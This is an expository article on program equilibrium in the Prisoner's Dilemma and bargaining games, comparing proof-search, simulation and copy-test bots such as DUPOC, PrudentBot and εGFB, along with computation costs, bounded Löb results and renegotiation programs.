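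P's tests can only make it cooperate, so opponents can prove that P cooperates without proving that any of its tests fail. But to prove that a version of P without a random clause defects against DefectBot, they must prove that all its tests fail, whatever order the tests run in, because it defects only if none passes.

### Searching first or shortening the simulation

Filan's idea avoids the long chain of simulations by searching for a proof first. Oesterheld's compiler always simulates, but avoids the chain by detecting the recursion.

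Oesterheld's method also works in games where programs do more than copy each other. The compiler draws the depth of the chain at random and starts with the action that the last program plays without looking at its opponent. It then works back up the chain, applying each program's rule for responding to the other player. Oesterheld agreed with Filan that recognising such patterns already amounts to checking specific kinds of proofs.

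Filan's method puts the search into the program's text, so every opponent that simulates the program has to run the search too. Oesterheld's method leaves the text as the short εGFB, which is easy to prove things about. But BudgetBot would benefit only if its own simulations went through the same compiler. The compiler also needs the pattern built in beforehand, while a proof search can handle an unfamiliar program if a short enough proof exists.

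### When computation has a price

So far, running a test has not reduced the player's payoff. Even a small deduction changes which programs are in equilibrium. Suppose each layer of proof search subtracts c from its player's payoff. CooperateBot and DefectBot lose nothing, and DUPOC loses c. PrudentBot loses 2c, because its second search involves reasoning about what PA can't prove.

Two DUPOCs now earn 3 − c each. Either player can earn 3 by switching to CooperateBot, which DUPOC also cooperates with, so the pair is no longer an equilibrium, however small c is. Two CooperateBots aren't in equilibrium either, but two DefectBots still are.

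Cooperation can survive if the players choose their programs at random. For c up to 1/2, the following mixture is in equilibrium with itself:

| Program | Probability | Average payoff against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | c | 3 − c, because PrudentBot exploits it |
| PrudentBot | c/3 | 3 + c − 2c, because it exploits CooperateBot |
| DUPOC | the rest | 3 − c |
| DefectBot | 0 | 1 + 3c |

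With c = 0.03, players submit DUPOC 96 percent of the time, CooperateBot 3 percent and PrudentBot 1 percent. Each player earns 2.97 on average, the same as if both always submitted DUPOC. Submitting CooperateBot saves the charge, but it is risky because the other player occasionally submits PrudentBot.

A program that halves PrudentBot's computation by using only one layer of searches can't replace it. In the level-by-level method, such a program's move at level 1 depends only on what its opponent did at level 0. DUPOC and CooperateBot both cooperate with everyone at level 0, so if the program defects against CooperateBot at level 1, it also defects against DUPOC. DUPOC then finds no proof of cooperation and defects.

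Programs that use the copy test can form an equilibrium without mixing even when running time reduces payoffs. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) multiplies a player's payoff by a number δ slightly below 1 for every step that the player's program takes. Programs that never halt earn nothing. The equilibrium programs first compare texts. Only if the texts differ do they simulate the opponent and choose the action that hurts it most, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect. Two equilibrium programs never reach the simulation, so it doesn't reduce their payoffs. A player who submits CooperateBot to avoid the time the comparison takes loses the other player's cooperation.

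P has no such protection, because it cooperates with CooperateBot. When two copies of P meet, each runs one text comparison, and either player could avoid this by switching to CooperateBot. With P's usual order, the gain from switching is tiny. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹², so a comparison of 10,000 steps reduces the 3 points by about 0.00000003. If the proof clause came first and took a billion steps, the loss would be about 0.003. Between two versions of P that go through 100 such searches, it would be almost 0.3.

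*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes the programs in Fortnow's equilibrium as fragile in the same way as other copy tests, which defect if one player writes in C++ and the other in Python. To make its own comparison worth running, P would at least have to defect against CooperateBot, which none of its present tests can make it do.

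## Tests that can forbid cooperation

P's tests can only make it cooperate. A designer can also add a veto, as in EBot. If the veto test passes, the program defects whatever the other tests find. A veto only turns cooperation into defection, so it can't make a program exploitable if the accepting tests are still sound for the new program. But it can stop the program from cooperating with its own copy, which the equilibrium condition also requires.

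### When verdicts conflict

If the opponent q is deterministic and always halts, q(P) is a single fixed action. A simulation that runs q on P's exact text to the end returns that action, and a system that proves only true statements can't prove that q takes a different one. A failed proof search doesn't contradict a simulation that returns C, because the failure leaves q's action open. Contradictions arise only if a simulation isn't faithful, for instance because it edits q's code or stops too early.

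A veto can conflict with a proof or a simulation even when both are correct. For example, CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot, which is a reason to cooperate with it, but it also cooperates with DefectBot, which PrudentBot treats as a reason to defect. A program that uses both kinds of test therefore needs a rule for which takes priority. If it runs its tests from top to bottom, their order determines the priority.

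### Looking for defection first

The order can matter even if the two tests can never both pass. Compare these programs:

```
DefectFirst(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(DefectFirst) = D":
        return D
    if PA proves "opponent(DefectFirst) = C":
        return C
    return D

CooperateFirst(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(CooperateFirst) = C":
        return C
    if PA proves "opponent(CooperateFirst) = D":
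        return D
    return D
```

If PA is consistent, at most one of the two searches can succeed, so the search for defection seems pointless in both programs. Without it, an opponent that provably defects would reach the last line, and the program would defect anyway. But the search affects what PA can prove about the program, as the match between two copies of DefectFirst shows:

1. Let X be the statement "DefectFirst(DefectFirst) = D". If X has a proof, the first search finds it and DefectFirst defects. So PA proves □X → X.
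2. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.
3. The first search succeeds, both copies defect, and each player earns 1.

Replacing D with C in the same three steps shows that two copies of CooperateFirst cooperate and earn 3 each. No published paper compares these two programs, but the argument for DefectFirst is the one Critch and colleagues use for CUPOD.

DefectFirst is unexploitable, since it cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates. But two copies of DefectFirst are not in equilibrium, because a player facing DefectFirst earns 3 by submitting CooperateBot and only 1 by submitting DefectFirst. Against CooperateBot, DefectFirst's first search fails and its second succeeds, so it cooperates.

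DefectFirst also fails to cooperate with DUPOC, for the same reason as the earlier program that first checks PA for a contradiction. PA can't prove that the first search fails, so it can't prove that DefectFirst cooperates, and DUPOC defects. The same is true of any program that starts by searching for a PA proof of some statement and defects if it finds one. In the level-by-level method, such a program defects at level 0.

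### CUPOD and DIMCID

CUPOD(k) runs the same first search as DefectFirst but cooperates if the search fails. Critch and colleagues show that it never defects against a cooperator. However, it can be exploited. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot because a proof that DefectBot defects takes more than ten characters, while CUPOD(10⁹) finds the proof and defects.

CUPOD also loses to DUPOC. Critch and colleagues had conjectured this, and Duclaux and colleagues proved it for every k in a particular proof system. Their proof uses the symmetry between the two programs:

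1. Swapping C and D throughout DUPOC's code, including in the statement it tries to prove, turns it into CUPOD.
2. The proof system consists of PA and two extra symbols for the actions. An axiom states that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which is which. Swapping the symbols in a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.
3. So DUPOC's search succeeds exactly when CUPOD's does. If both succeed, DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. If both fail, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.
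4. DUPOC is unexploitable, which rules out the first case.

DUPOC therefore earns 4 and CUPOD earns 0. Step 2 is difficult because proofs refer to a program by a number that encodes its text, and swapping the two action symbols elsewhere in the proof doesn't change that number. Duclaux and colleagues instead describe each program by an expression that contains the two action symbols, so the swap turns a description of DUPOC into one of CUPOD.

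A veto aimed at exploiters can also block cooperation with everyone. DIMCID(k), another program by Critch and colleagues, defects if it finds a proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that it defects against every opponent once k is large enough, contradicting Critch and colleagues' statement that it cooperates with CooperateBot. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is true whenever DIMCID defects. A proof that DIMCID defects is therefore enough to make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The argument doesn't depend on the opponent or on what DIMCID does when its proof search fails, so any program that starts with this veto defects against everyone.

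### PrudentBot's veto

PrudentBot defects unless PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. This requirement lets it score 4 instead of 3 against CooperateBot, and with unlimited searches it still cooperates with DUPOC and with a copy of itself. Critch and colleagues suggest that such programs could drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

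PrudentBot's veto applies when a search fails. If it instead applied when a search succeeds, the program would start with "if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, defect". This program would still defect against CooperateBot, but it would also defect at level 0, like DefectFirst, and would lose the cooperation of DUPOC and of its own copy. PrudentBot avoids this because, if PA were inconsistent, both of its searches would succeed and it would cooperate.

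PrudentBot needs PA+1 because programs such as DUPOC and CIMCIC defect only when a search fails, and PA can't prove that a search fails without assuming its own consistency. Oesterheld uses PA+1 to show that PrudentBot and CIMCIC cooperate:

1. PA+1 proves that CIMCIC defects against DefectBot, and PA can verify that this proof exists. So PA knows that CIMCIC passes the veto.
2. PA therefore proves that if "CIMCIC cooperates with PrudentBot" has a proof, PrudentBot cooperates.
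3. From CIMCIC's code, PA proves that if "PrudentBot cooperates with CIMCIC" has a proof, CIMCIC cooperates.
4. Together these show that if "CIMCIC cooperates with PrudentBot" has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

The gain against CooperateBot disappears if CooperateBot passes an accepting test that runs before the veto. Suppose a designer puts DUPOC's proof search at the top of PrudentBot. CooperateBot passes this test, so the program cooperates and its player earns 3. Every opponent that PrudentBot would accept also passes DUPOC's test, so the rest of the program never changes the result. An accepting simulation at the top would also accept CooperateBot. A designer should put an accepting test before a veto only if the veto shouldn't apply to the opponents that pass the test.

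### Whether to exploit CooperateBot

Barasz and colleagues regard cooperating with CooperateBot as a mistake. In their example, a person with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect friends. The virus could "defect" by mutating into a form severe enough to put its host in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. This is formally a Prisoner's Dilemma against a CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends in return for the virus staying mild.

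In the conversation with Filan, Oesterheld was less sure. He said a program has no reason to cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it. But if someone who understands program games submits CooperateBot, it may be part of a larger strategy. That player might choose at random from a list of programs: the first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates if its opponent cooperates with the first, the third cooperates if its opponent cooperates with the second, and so on. A program that defects against CooperateBot then loses the cooperation of the second program.

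Suppose the other player submits the first program with probability ε, and each later program is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before. Defecting against a program on the list raises the player's payoff by 1 if the other player submitted that program, but lowers it by 3 if they submitted the next one. So defecting is worthwhile only if 1 > 3(1 − ε), or ε > 2/3. εGFB has the same limit, and Oesterheld noted that the two schemes are similar. Here the player makes the random choice instead of the program.

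The second program on the list follows TitForTatBot's rule. PrudentBot and TitForTatBot defect against each other, while DUPOC and TitForTatBot cooperate with each other. PrudentBot therefore earns 1 more than DUPOC from CooperateBot and 2 less from TitForTatBot. With only those two possible opponents, PrudentBot would be the better choice only if CooperateBots were more than twice as common as TitForTatBots.

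Filan replied that most things in the world are not agents. A water bottle doesn't change its behaviour according to how someone treats it, and a program that cooperated with all such things would do badly. Filan also pointed out that people submit poorly designed programs to real tournaments, and that a good program should exploit them. Oesterheld agreed about tournaments and guessed that perhaps 30 percent of entries fundamentally don't work, but that very few would use a scheme like the list.

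They also discussed a program that first judges whether a strategic player wrote its opponent. Filan worried that different programs would make this judgement differently, and that the extra code would make it harder to prove things about the program. In a repeated game, a player can defect once to see how the other player reacts, but a program that plays only once can't do this.

### Testing whether defection is safe

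PrudentBot checks only how its opponent treats DefectBot. Filan called this the wrong counterfactual because what matters is whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected. For example, if a program defects against DefectBot's exact text and cooperates with every other program, PrudentBot cooperates with it and earns 3, although defecting would earn 4.

Filan wanted a program that cooperates only if the opponent's cooperation depends on its own. A natural first attempt, cooperating if PA proves "my opponent cooperates if and only if I do", fails against CooperateBot. Because CooperateBot always cooperates, the statement reduces to "I cooperate". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the program cooperates, so it does.

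A more promising idea from the conversation is to search first for a proof of "if I defect, my opponent still cooperates", and to defect if the search finds one. TryDefect here means any program with this veto. The proof is easy to find against CooperateBot, so TryDefect earns 4. Filan and Oesterheld thought it might also cooperate with a copy of itself, but Oesterheld worried PA couldn't prove that the veto doesn't apply. Whether TryDefect cooperates with its copy depends on the test that follows the veto.

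Two copies always take the same action, so the statement "If I defect, my copy still cooperates" is true only if both cooperate. PA can therefore prove this statement exactly when it can prove that the copy cooperates.

- **If DUPOC's test follows:** both searches look for essentially the same proof. If it exists, the veto applies and the program defects. If it doesn't, DUPOC's test fails and the program defects too.
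- **If CIMCIC's test follows:** the veto can't apply, because a proof that the copies cooperate would make them defect, and the proof would be false. The program then reaches CIMCIC's test, which any exact copy passes, and cooperates.

The second version is unexploitable, so two copies are in equilibrium. Differently written versions of it also cooperate if their searches are unlimited. Löb's theorem shows that they take the same action, and the argument for exact copies then applies.

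The LessWrong post *yet more modal combat* describes a program that uses a weak proof system, such as PA, and a stronger one, such as PA+1. The program defects if the weak system proves that the opponent cooperates. If only the strong system proves it, the program cooperates, and otherwise it defects. PA can prove that CooperateBot cooperates, so the program defects against it and earns 4. When two copies of the program meet, PA can't prove that they cooperate, since such a proof would make them defect. PA+1 can prove it, so they cooperate. If the program searched for a proof in PA+1 first, the PA test would never forbid cooperation, because PA+1 proves everything that PA does.

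A commenter on the GreaterWrong mirror of the post *Yet More Modal Combat* suggested the name Explobot and pointed out that it and a FairBot that uses PA both defect. TryDefect has the same problem, for the reason given for DefectFirst. The table shows each program's payoff with unlimited searches. It uses the version of TryDefect with CIMCIC's test.

| Program | Against its own copy | Against CooperateBot | Against DUPOC |
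|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| DefectFirst | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| TryDefect | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Explobot, with PA and PA+1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Only PrudentBot gets the best result in every column, and Barasz and colleagues prove that it needs a third party such as DefectBot for this. Suppose a modal agent X uses no third party, so that its action depends only on what it can prove about the opponent's action toward X. If X and DUPOC cooperate, DUPOC must have proved that X cooperates. PA can verify that proof, so it proves that DUPOC cooperates with X. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X, so X must act the same way toward both and cooperates with CooperateBot too.

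### PrudentBot with limited searches

These results assume that searches can go on forever. In 2022, Critch and colleagues listed the existence of a version of PrudentBot with limited searches as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues define one, PrudentBot(k), which uses the same limit k for both searches. Limited searches have no direct equivalent of moving from PA to PA+1.

They study it in the proof system from the DUPOC–CUPOD result, which they formalised in Lean. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months. Lean checks every step, so a reader has to trust only the checker, the logic library it builds on, and ten definitions, such as the length of a proof. About 96,000 of the lines prove an assumption made by Critch and colleagues, that if a statement has a short proof, the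 system can prove that such a proof exists without needing too much more space.

The difficulty for PrudentBot(k) is that it has to prove, within k symbols, that DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot. DUPOC(k) defects because it finds no proof of at most k symbols that DefectBot cooperates. If the system could prove a contradiction in few enough symbols, DUPOC(k) would find such a proof and cooperate, so PrudentBot(k)'s proof has to rule out contradictions that short.

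Let Con(n) be the statement "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". For any particular n, the system can prove Con(n) by going through every string of up to n symbols, but that proof is astronomically long. It is not known whether Con(n) has a proof of only about n symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that any proof of Con(n) needs at least n^c symbols, for some fixed c > 0, but c may be well below 1, so their result doesn't rule out a proof of length n. Duclaux and colleagues show that if PrudentBot(k) finds its proof about DUPOC(k), then for some n just below k, the system has a proof of Con(n) that is barely longer than k symbols.

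The table shows what this means for large k.

| Opponent | If PrudentBot(k) finds the proof it needs | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| DUPOC(k) | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| CIMCIC(k) | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| CUPOD(k) | Both defect | PrudentBot earns 4 |
| CooperateBot | PrudentBot earns 4 | PrudentBot earns 4 |

Duclaux and colleagues give outcomes for PrudentBot(k) against 14 programs, including itself. If it never finds the proofs it needs, it defects against all of them. Two copies would then not be in equilibrium, because a player could earn 3 instead of 1 by switching to the program that defects against DefectBot's exact text and cooperates with everyone else. PrudentBot(k) can easily prove that this program cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, so it would cooperate. The same uncertainty about whether proofs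 are found affects nine of the 78 pairings among the 12 programs in Duclaux and colleagues' main table. They settle the other 69.

Replacing the second search with a simulation of the opponent against DefectBot doesn't help. The simulation would correctly show that a copy of PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. But to prove that the copy cooperates, the first search would still have to prove that the copy's simulation returns D, which again requires a short proof that a search failed.

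A much larger limit for the second search does help. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and a large k, 100ᵏ symbols are enough to write out a complete failed search of length k. PA can then show, without assuming its own consistency, that the second search succeeds. Either the search of length k fails and the record of its failure fits within the limit, or PA has a short contradiction, from which it can prove anything. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then makes two copies cooperate for large k. The code has to give the second limit as a formula, since the number written out in digits would be too long for the first search. No computer could run this program for large k, since for k = 1,000 the second search would cover proofs of up to 10²⁰⁰⁰ symbols. *Yet More Modal Combat* suggests a similar limit for Explobot's stronger system.

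### A copy test before the veto

A cheaper repair is to put an exact-copy test before the veto. For DefectFirst, it looks like this:

```
Repaired(opponent):
    if opponent's text = Repaired's text:
        return C
    if PA proves "opponent(Repaired) = D":
        return D
    if PA proves "opponent(Repaired) = C":
        return C
    return D
```

Two copies of Repaired now cooperate after one comparison and never reach the veto. As in P, the copy test is sound, so Repaired is still unexploitable. Two copies are therefore in equilibrium. Switching to CooperateBot still earns 3, which is no longer an improvement. If the copy test came after the veto, the argument from Löb's theorem would apply as before and the copies would defect.

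Putting a copy test at the top also repairs PrudentBot(k), whatever the answer to the question about consistency proofs. Two identical PrudentBots then cooperate for every k, and the program still earns 4 against CooperateBot if k is large enough.

But the repair doesn't help when the programs' text differs. Suppose two players submit versions of Repaired that differ by one space. Each defects if it finds a proof that the other defects. This is the Löbian circle from earlier with D in place of C, so PA proves that both defect, and both players earn 1. Repaired and DUPOC still defect against each other, and whether PrudentBot(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k) still depends on the open question.

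The designer can exempt particular opponents by listing their texts before the veto. If Repaired lists DUPOC(k), Repaired and DUPOC(k) cooperate with each other when k is large enough, but the veto would still apply to a DUPOC with a different limit. If the veto rejects every opponent that reaches it, as DIMCID's does, a program that starts with a copy test would behave exactly like CwC.

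## When passing tests call for different actions

The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one way to cooperate, so a passing test determines which action to play. Other games have several cooperative outcomes, and the players may rank them differently. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) calls these games bargaining problems and notes that research on learning agents has typically used games with a single cooperative outcome that everyone can accept.

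In the following example, each player chooses A, B or D.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 prefers agreeing on A and player 2 prefers agreeing on B, but both prefer either agreement to (D, D). Without programs, neither agreement is stable. If both play A, player 2 can earn 3 instead of 2 by switching to D, and player 1 can do the same if both play B. The only equilibrium is for both to play D. This game doesn't come from a published paper, and the results about it follow from the payoffs and the programs' code.

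A combined program needs an action for each test, and several tests can pass at once. For example, CIMCIC's test becomes two tests, "if I play A, my opponent plays A" and "if I play B, my opponent plays B". If two exact copies always take the same action, both statements are provable, and the program plays the action assigned to whichever test runs first.

Even programs that pass the copy test can choose mismatched actions if they know which player they act for. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* requires programs to know this because players can have different actions to choose from. Suppose both players submit the text "if the opponent is a copy, play my own player's favourite". Player 1's program plays A, player 2's plays B, and both players earn 0.

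### Opposite orders of proof search

AFirst looks for an agreement on A before it looks for one on B:

```
AFirst(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(AFirst) = A":
        return A
    if PA proves "opponent(AFirst) = B":
        return B
    return D
```

BFirst is the same program with A and B exchanged. Each plays A or B only after proving that the opponent does too, so neither ever earns less than 1 if PA proves only true statements. Both would accept either agreement, but the level-by-level method shows that they reach neither:

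| Level | AFirst against BFirst | BFirst against AFirst |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B |
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 | D | D |
| Settles on | D | D |

1. At level 0, every search succeeds, so each program plays its first choice.
2. At level 1, each program's first search fails because the opponent played the other action at level 0. The second search succeeds, so both programs switch and miss each other again.
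3. By level 2, each opponent has played both A and B at lower levels. No search succeeds, and both programs play D.

Each player earns 1. But two AFirsts play A at every level and earn 4 and 2, while two BFirsts earn 2 and 4. Replacing the searches with CIMCIC's two tests gives the same results.

Limiting the proof searches doesn't help. Exchanging A and B turns AFirst into BFirst, so if the proof system treats the two labels alike, AFirst plays A exactly when BFirst plays B, and plays B exactly when BFirst plays A. They therefore never both play A or both play B. Since each plays A or B only when its opponent plays the same action, both play D. Duclaux and colleagues used the same kind of exchange to show that CUPOD loses to DUPOC.

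Oesterheld told Filan that a proof-based program has to "try the good thing first", but here the two authors disagree about which agreement is the good one.

### Stubborn opponents

Two copies of AFirst choose the same action, but they are not in equilibrium. Player 2 can instead submit AlwaysB, which plays B against every program. AFirst proves this and plays B too, so player 2 earns 4 instead of 2. Being unexploitable and cooperating with a copy was enough for an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is not enough in this game because the opponent can still gain by switching programs.

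The designer can remove that reason by deleting the second search. The resulting program, OnlyA, plays A if it proves that its opponent plays A, and otherwise D. Two OnlyAs are in equilibrium because player 1 already earns the highest payoff in the game, and player 2 can't earn more than 2 against a program that never plays B. Two OnlyBs are in equilibrium for the same reason. But OnlyA and OnlyB play D against each other and earn 1 each, and AlwaysA and AlwaysB earn nothing against each other. A program that accepts either A or B reaches agreement with more opponents, but an opponent that accepts only one of them can determine which one they play.

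### Simulations that start from different actions

SimA plays A with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. SimB does the same but starts from B. Two SimAs always agree on A. When SimA meets SimB, the result depends on which program ends the chain of simulations. SimA plays A if the chain stops after an even number of simulations, which has probability 1/(2 − ε). SimB plays B with the same probability. Their random choices are independent, so they play different actions with probability

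1 − 2(1 − ε)/(2 − ε)².

This approaches one half as ε shrinks and is within 0.002 percentage points of it at ε = 0.01. Each player earns 3 on average when the actions match and 0 when they don't, so each earns about 1.5 overall.

A shared random string makes things worse, because the programs then always mismatch and both players earn 0. Suppose both programs use the string as Cooper and colleagues propose, with ε = 0.1, and it begins 0.42, 0.77, 0.05. SimA simulates SimB, which simulates SimA, which stops and plays A. SimB's chain has the same length but ends with SimB, which plays B. Every other string also produces a mismatch, since the two chains always have the same length but end with different programs.

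Simulating programs are also vulnerable to stubborn opponents. Against SimA, AlwaysB earns 4 whenever SimA copies it, which averages 3.96 for ε = 0.01.

### A common order or a lottery

Programs that mirror each other need a rule that treats A and B differently. Alphabetical order is one such rule, because it gives both programs the same first choice, whichever player runs them. The rule "try my own player's favourite first" can also be written identically in both programs, but it makes them try A and B in opposite orders.

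A common order can still fail if one program skips a deal. AFirst and OnlyB both accept B, but AFirst plays A at level 0, so OnlyB can't prove in PA that AFirst plays B. OnlyB therefore plays D from level 1 on, and AFirst does the same from level 2 on. Assigning a stronger proof system to each later deal, with PA for A and PA+1 for B, can prevent this. Level 0 doesn't affect searches in PA+1, so both programs play B from level 1 on. But player 2 now earns 4 by skipping A, so the common order doesn't remove the incentive to be stubborn.

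A lottery can equalize the players' average payoffs. Suppose both programs read a shared random number between 0 and 1. If it is below w, they accept only deal A, and otherwise only deal B. Player 1 then earns 2 + 2w on average and player 2 earns 4 − 2w, so w = 0.5 gives each of them 3. Two copies of this program are in equilibrium for any w, because neither player can do better than accept the deal the lottery picks.

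If the players choose different values of w, their programs still agree some of the time. With w = 0.7 for player 1 and w = 0.3 for player 2, the programs pick the same deal 60 percent of the time and each player earns 2.2. Exaggerating doesn't help a player. If player 2 chooses w = 0.5, player 1 earns 3 by choosing the same value and 2.5 by choosing w = 1.

Oesterheld told Filan that in games with different kinds of cooperation, cooperating "in slightly the wrong way" should still lead to a good outcome. Papers on program equilibrium usually don't formalize this idea, partly because it is unclear which deviations count as harmless.

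The players can also use a lottery to choose their programs. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that players who choose independently can reproduce any joint lottery over actions. One player picks a program at random, and the other players' programs base their actions on it. In the A–B–D game, player 1 could flip a coin to choose between OnlyA and OnlyB, and player 2 could submit a program that accepts either. But player 1 would do better by always submitting OnlyA.

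To prevent this, each player can put a random bit in their program. The programs play A if the bits are equal and B if they differ, and they play D against any program that doesn't follow this scheme. As with the random seeds for a shared string, neither player can bias the outcome alone, so both earn 3 on average and neither gains by switching to another program.

### Renegotiation programs

A program can also make a firm demand but include a fallback in case it clashes with the other program's demand. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study such programs without assuming that the players are in equilibrium. Each player submits the program that does best against the programs they expect from the other player, and those expectations may be wrong.

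In the Scheduling Game, two AI assistants choose a time for a meeting. Slot 1 gives the first assistant 3 and the second 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If they choose different slots, both get 0. If each assistant is confident enough that the other will give way, both submit programs that always demand their favourite slot, and the meeting doesn't happen.

A renegotiation program handles such clashes as follows:

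```
Renegotiate(opponent):
    if opponent is not a renegotiation program:
        return default(opponent)
    outcome = result of the two defaults playing each other
    if both programs propose the same improvement on outcome:
        return own part of the improvement
    return own part of outcome
```

In the A–B–D game, the players could use AlwaysA and AlwaysB as defaults and propose (D, D) if these clash. Each would then earn 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this fallback a safe Pareto improvement, meaning that whatever the players' defaults, adding it to both programs never leaves either player worse off and sometimes leaves someone better off.

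The players still have to propose the same improvement. If player 1 proposes (A, A) and player 2 proposes (B, B), they still fail to coordinate. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program propose a set of outcomes, which can depend on how the other program chooses its set. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap that is efficient, meaning that neither player can gain without the other losing. *Cooperative Oracles* similarly gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited, formalising an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's.

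With these programs, DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, each player earns at least as much as in the efficient outcome they like least. In the A–B–D game, that is 2 each:

1. AlwaysA and AlwaysB clash, so both players would earn 0.
2. Player 1's program accepts every outcome that pays player 2 exactly 2 and player 1 at least 2. Player 2's program does the same with the roles exchanged.
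3. Only an outcome that pays 2 each is in both sets. No pair of actions pays this, but a shared lottery can, by choosing (A, A) and (B, B) a quarter of the time each and (D, D) the other half.

If the fallback were 3 each, player 2 would earn 3 by insisting on B and only 2 by giving in to A. With a fallback of 2, player 2 gains nothing by insisting. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that, under some beliefs, players fail to improve on this minimum for both.

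The guarantee requires players to be certain that if renegotiation fails, the other program will treat theirs just as it would have treated the default. They must also be certain that the other program won't withdraw any outcomes because they added the fallback. Programs with copy tests can violate the first condition. For example, one program in the Scheduling Game gives way only to the exact text "always Slot 1". If player 1 adds renegotiation to that text, the program stops giving way, and player 1 earns 0 instead of 3.

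DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the players know each other's payoffs, that their programs can recognise renegotiation programs, and that an indifferent player accepts more outcomes rather than fewer.

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues in a later research agenda that the version with sets needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally. In the A–B–D game, a player 2 who would otherwise have accepted A can now insist on B and still earn 2, while player 1's payoff drops from 4 to 2. The Center suggests withholding the fallback from an opponent who bargains harder because of it, but has not yet confirmed formally that this works.

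### What the authors have to agree on

The table compares what each approach pays in the A–B–D game with what the programs' authors have to settle in advance.

| Approach | Payoffs | Prior agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Proof searches in opposite orders | 1, 1 | None |
| Proof searches in a common order, A first | 4, 2 | The order, and a proof system for each deal if programs may skip some |
| Lottery with even odds | 3, 3 | The source of randomness, how to read it, and the odds |
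| Renegotiation with sets, after a clash | 2, 2 | The program template, the selection rule and a shared lottery |

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that agreeing on a selection rule involves no conflict of interest, because players can reach the same outcomes under any rule by changing their sets. They compare this choice to agreeing on a programming language for copy tests. The order of the deals and the odds of the lottery are harder to settle, because they determine who earns more.

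Equilibrium alone doesn't determine them. With a shared random string, the folk theorem of Cooper and colleagues covers every value of w from 0 to 1. Oesterheld told Filan that "almost everything can happen" in equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma too, including the earlier split in which one player cooperates only 60 percent of the time. Here, when both players submit OnlyA, the threat of D supports an uneven split in which player 1 earns 4 and player 2 accepts 2.

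## Which opponents the combined program gains and loses

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players don't have to settle which kind of cooperation they want, so programs written without prior agreement have a better chance of cooperating. Adding a test to a program changes both which opponents it cooperates with and which cooperate with it.

### Oesterheld's compatibility theorem

In 2022, Oesterheld asked whether programs that rely on different tests cooperate with each other. The answer covers DUPOC, CIMCIC, εGFB and the tolerant PrudentBot with threshold θ.

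> If ε is above 0 and at most 2/3, and θ is at most 1 − ε, then any two of these four programs cooperate with each other, and the pair is an equilibrium.

The four programs form ten pairs, counting each program's match with its own copy. Earlier papers had settled six. Oesterheld added CIMCIC with PrudentBot, and εGFB with each of the three proof-based programs. Every pair is an equilibrium because a player who faces any of the four programs can't earn more than 3. CwC isn't compatible with any of the four programs.

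The argument for DUPOC and εGFB is the same as the earlier one for P and εGFB. A proof that εGFB cooperates would make DUPOC cooperate, which would make εGFB cooperate, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The argument for CIMCIC doesn't require Löb's theorem, because εGFB's code directly provides the implication that CIMCIC searches for. Oesterheld explains these results by likening playing against εGFB to playing against a copy.

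Whether PrudentBot cooperates with εGFB depends on θ, because εGFB defects against DefectBot with probability exactly 1 − ε. If θ is at most 1 − ε, PrudentBot can prove that εGFB meets the threshold, and the rest of the argument is the same as for DUPOC. If θ is higher, the statement PrudentBot needs to prove is false, so it finds no proof and defects, and εGFB cooperates only with probability ε. Oesterheld's proposition lists the borderline case θ = 1 − ε under defection, but its proof and the final theorem both show that the programs cooperate there.

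### P and each test alone

Oesterheld did not consider P, but P's results against the same programs follow from its code. The table compares P with programs that use only the copy test (CwC), only the proof test (DUPOC) or only the simulation test (εGFB, which keeps its random clause so that it halts). Each cell lists the column program's action first, and "ε" means that a program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise defects.

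| Opponent | Copy test alone | Proof test alone | Simulation alone | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| Reworded copy | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| CwC | C, C | D, D | ε, D | ε, D |
| DUPOC | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |
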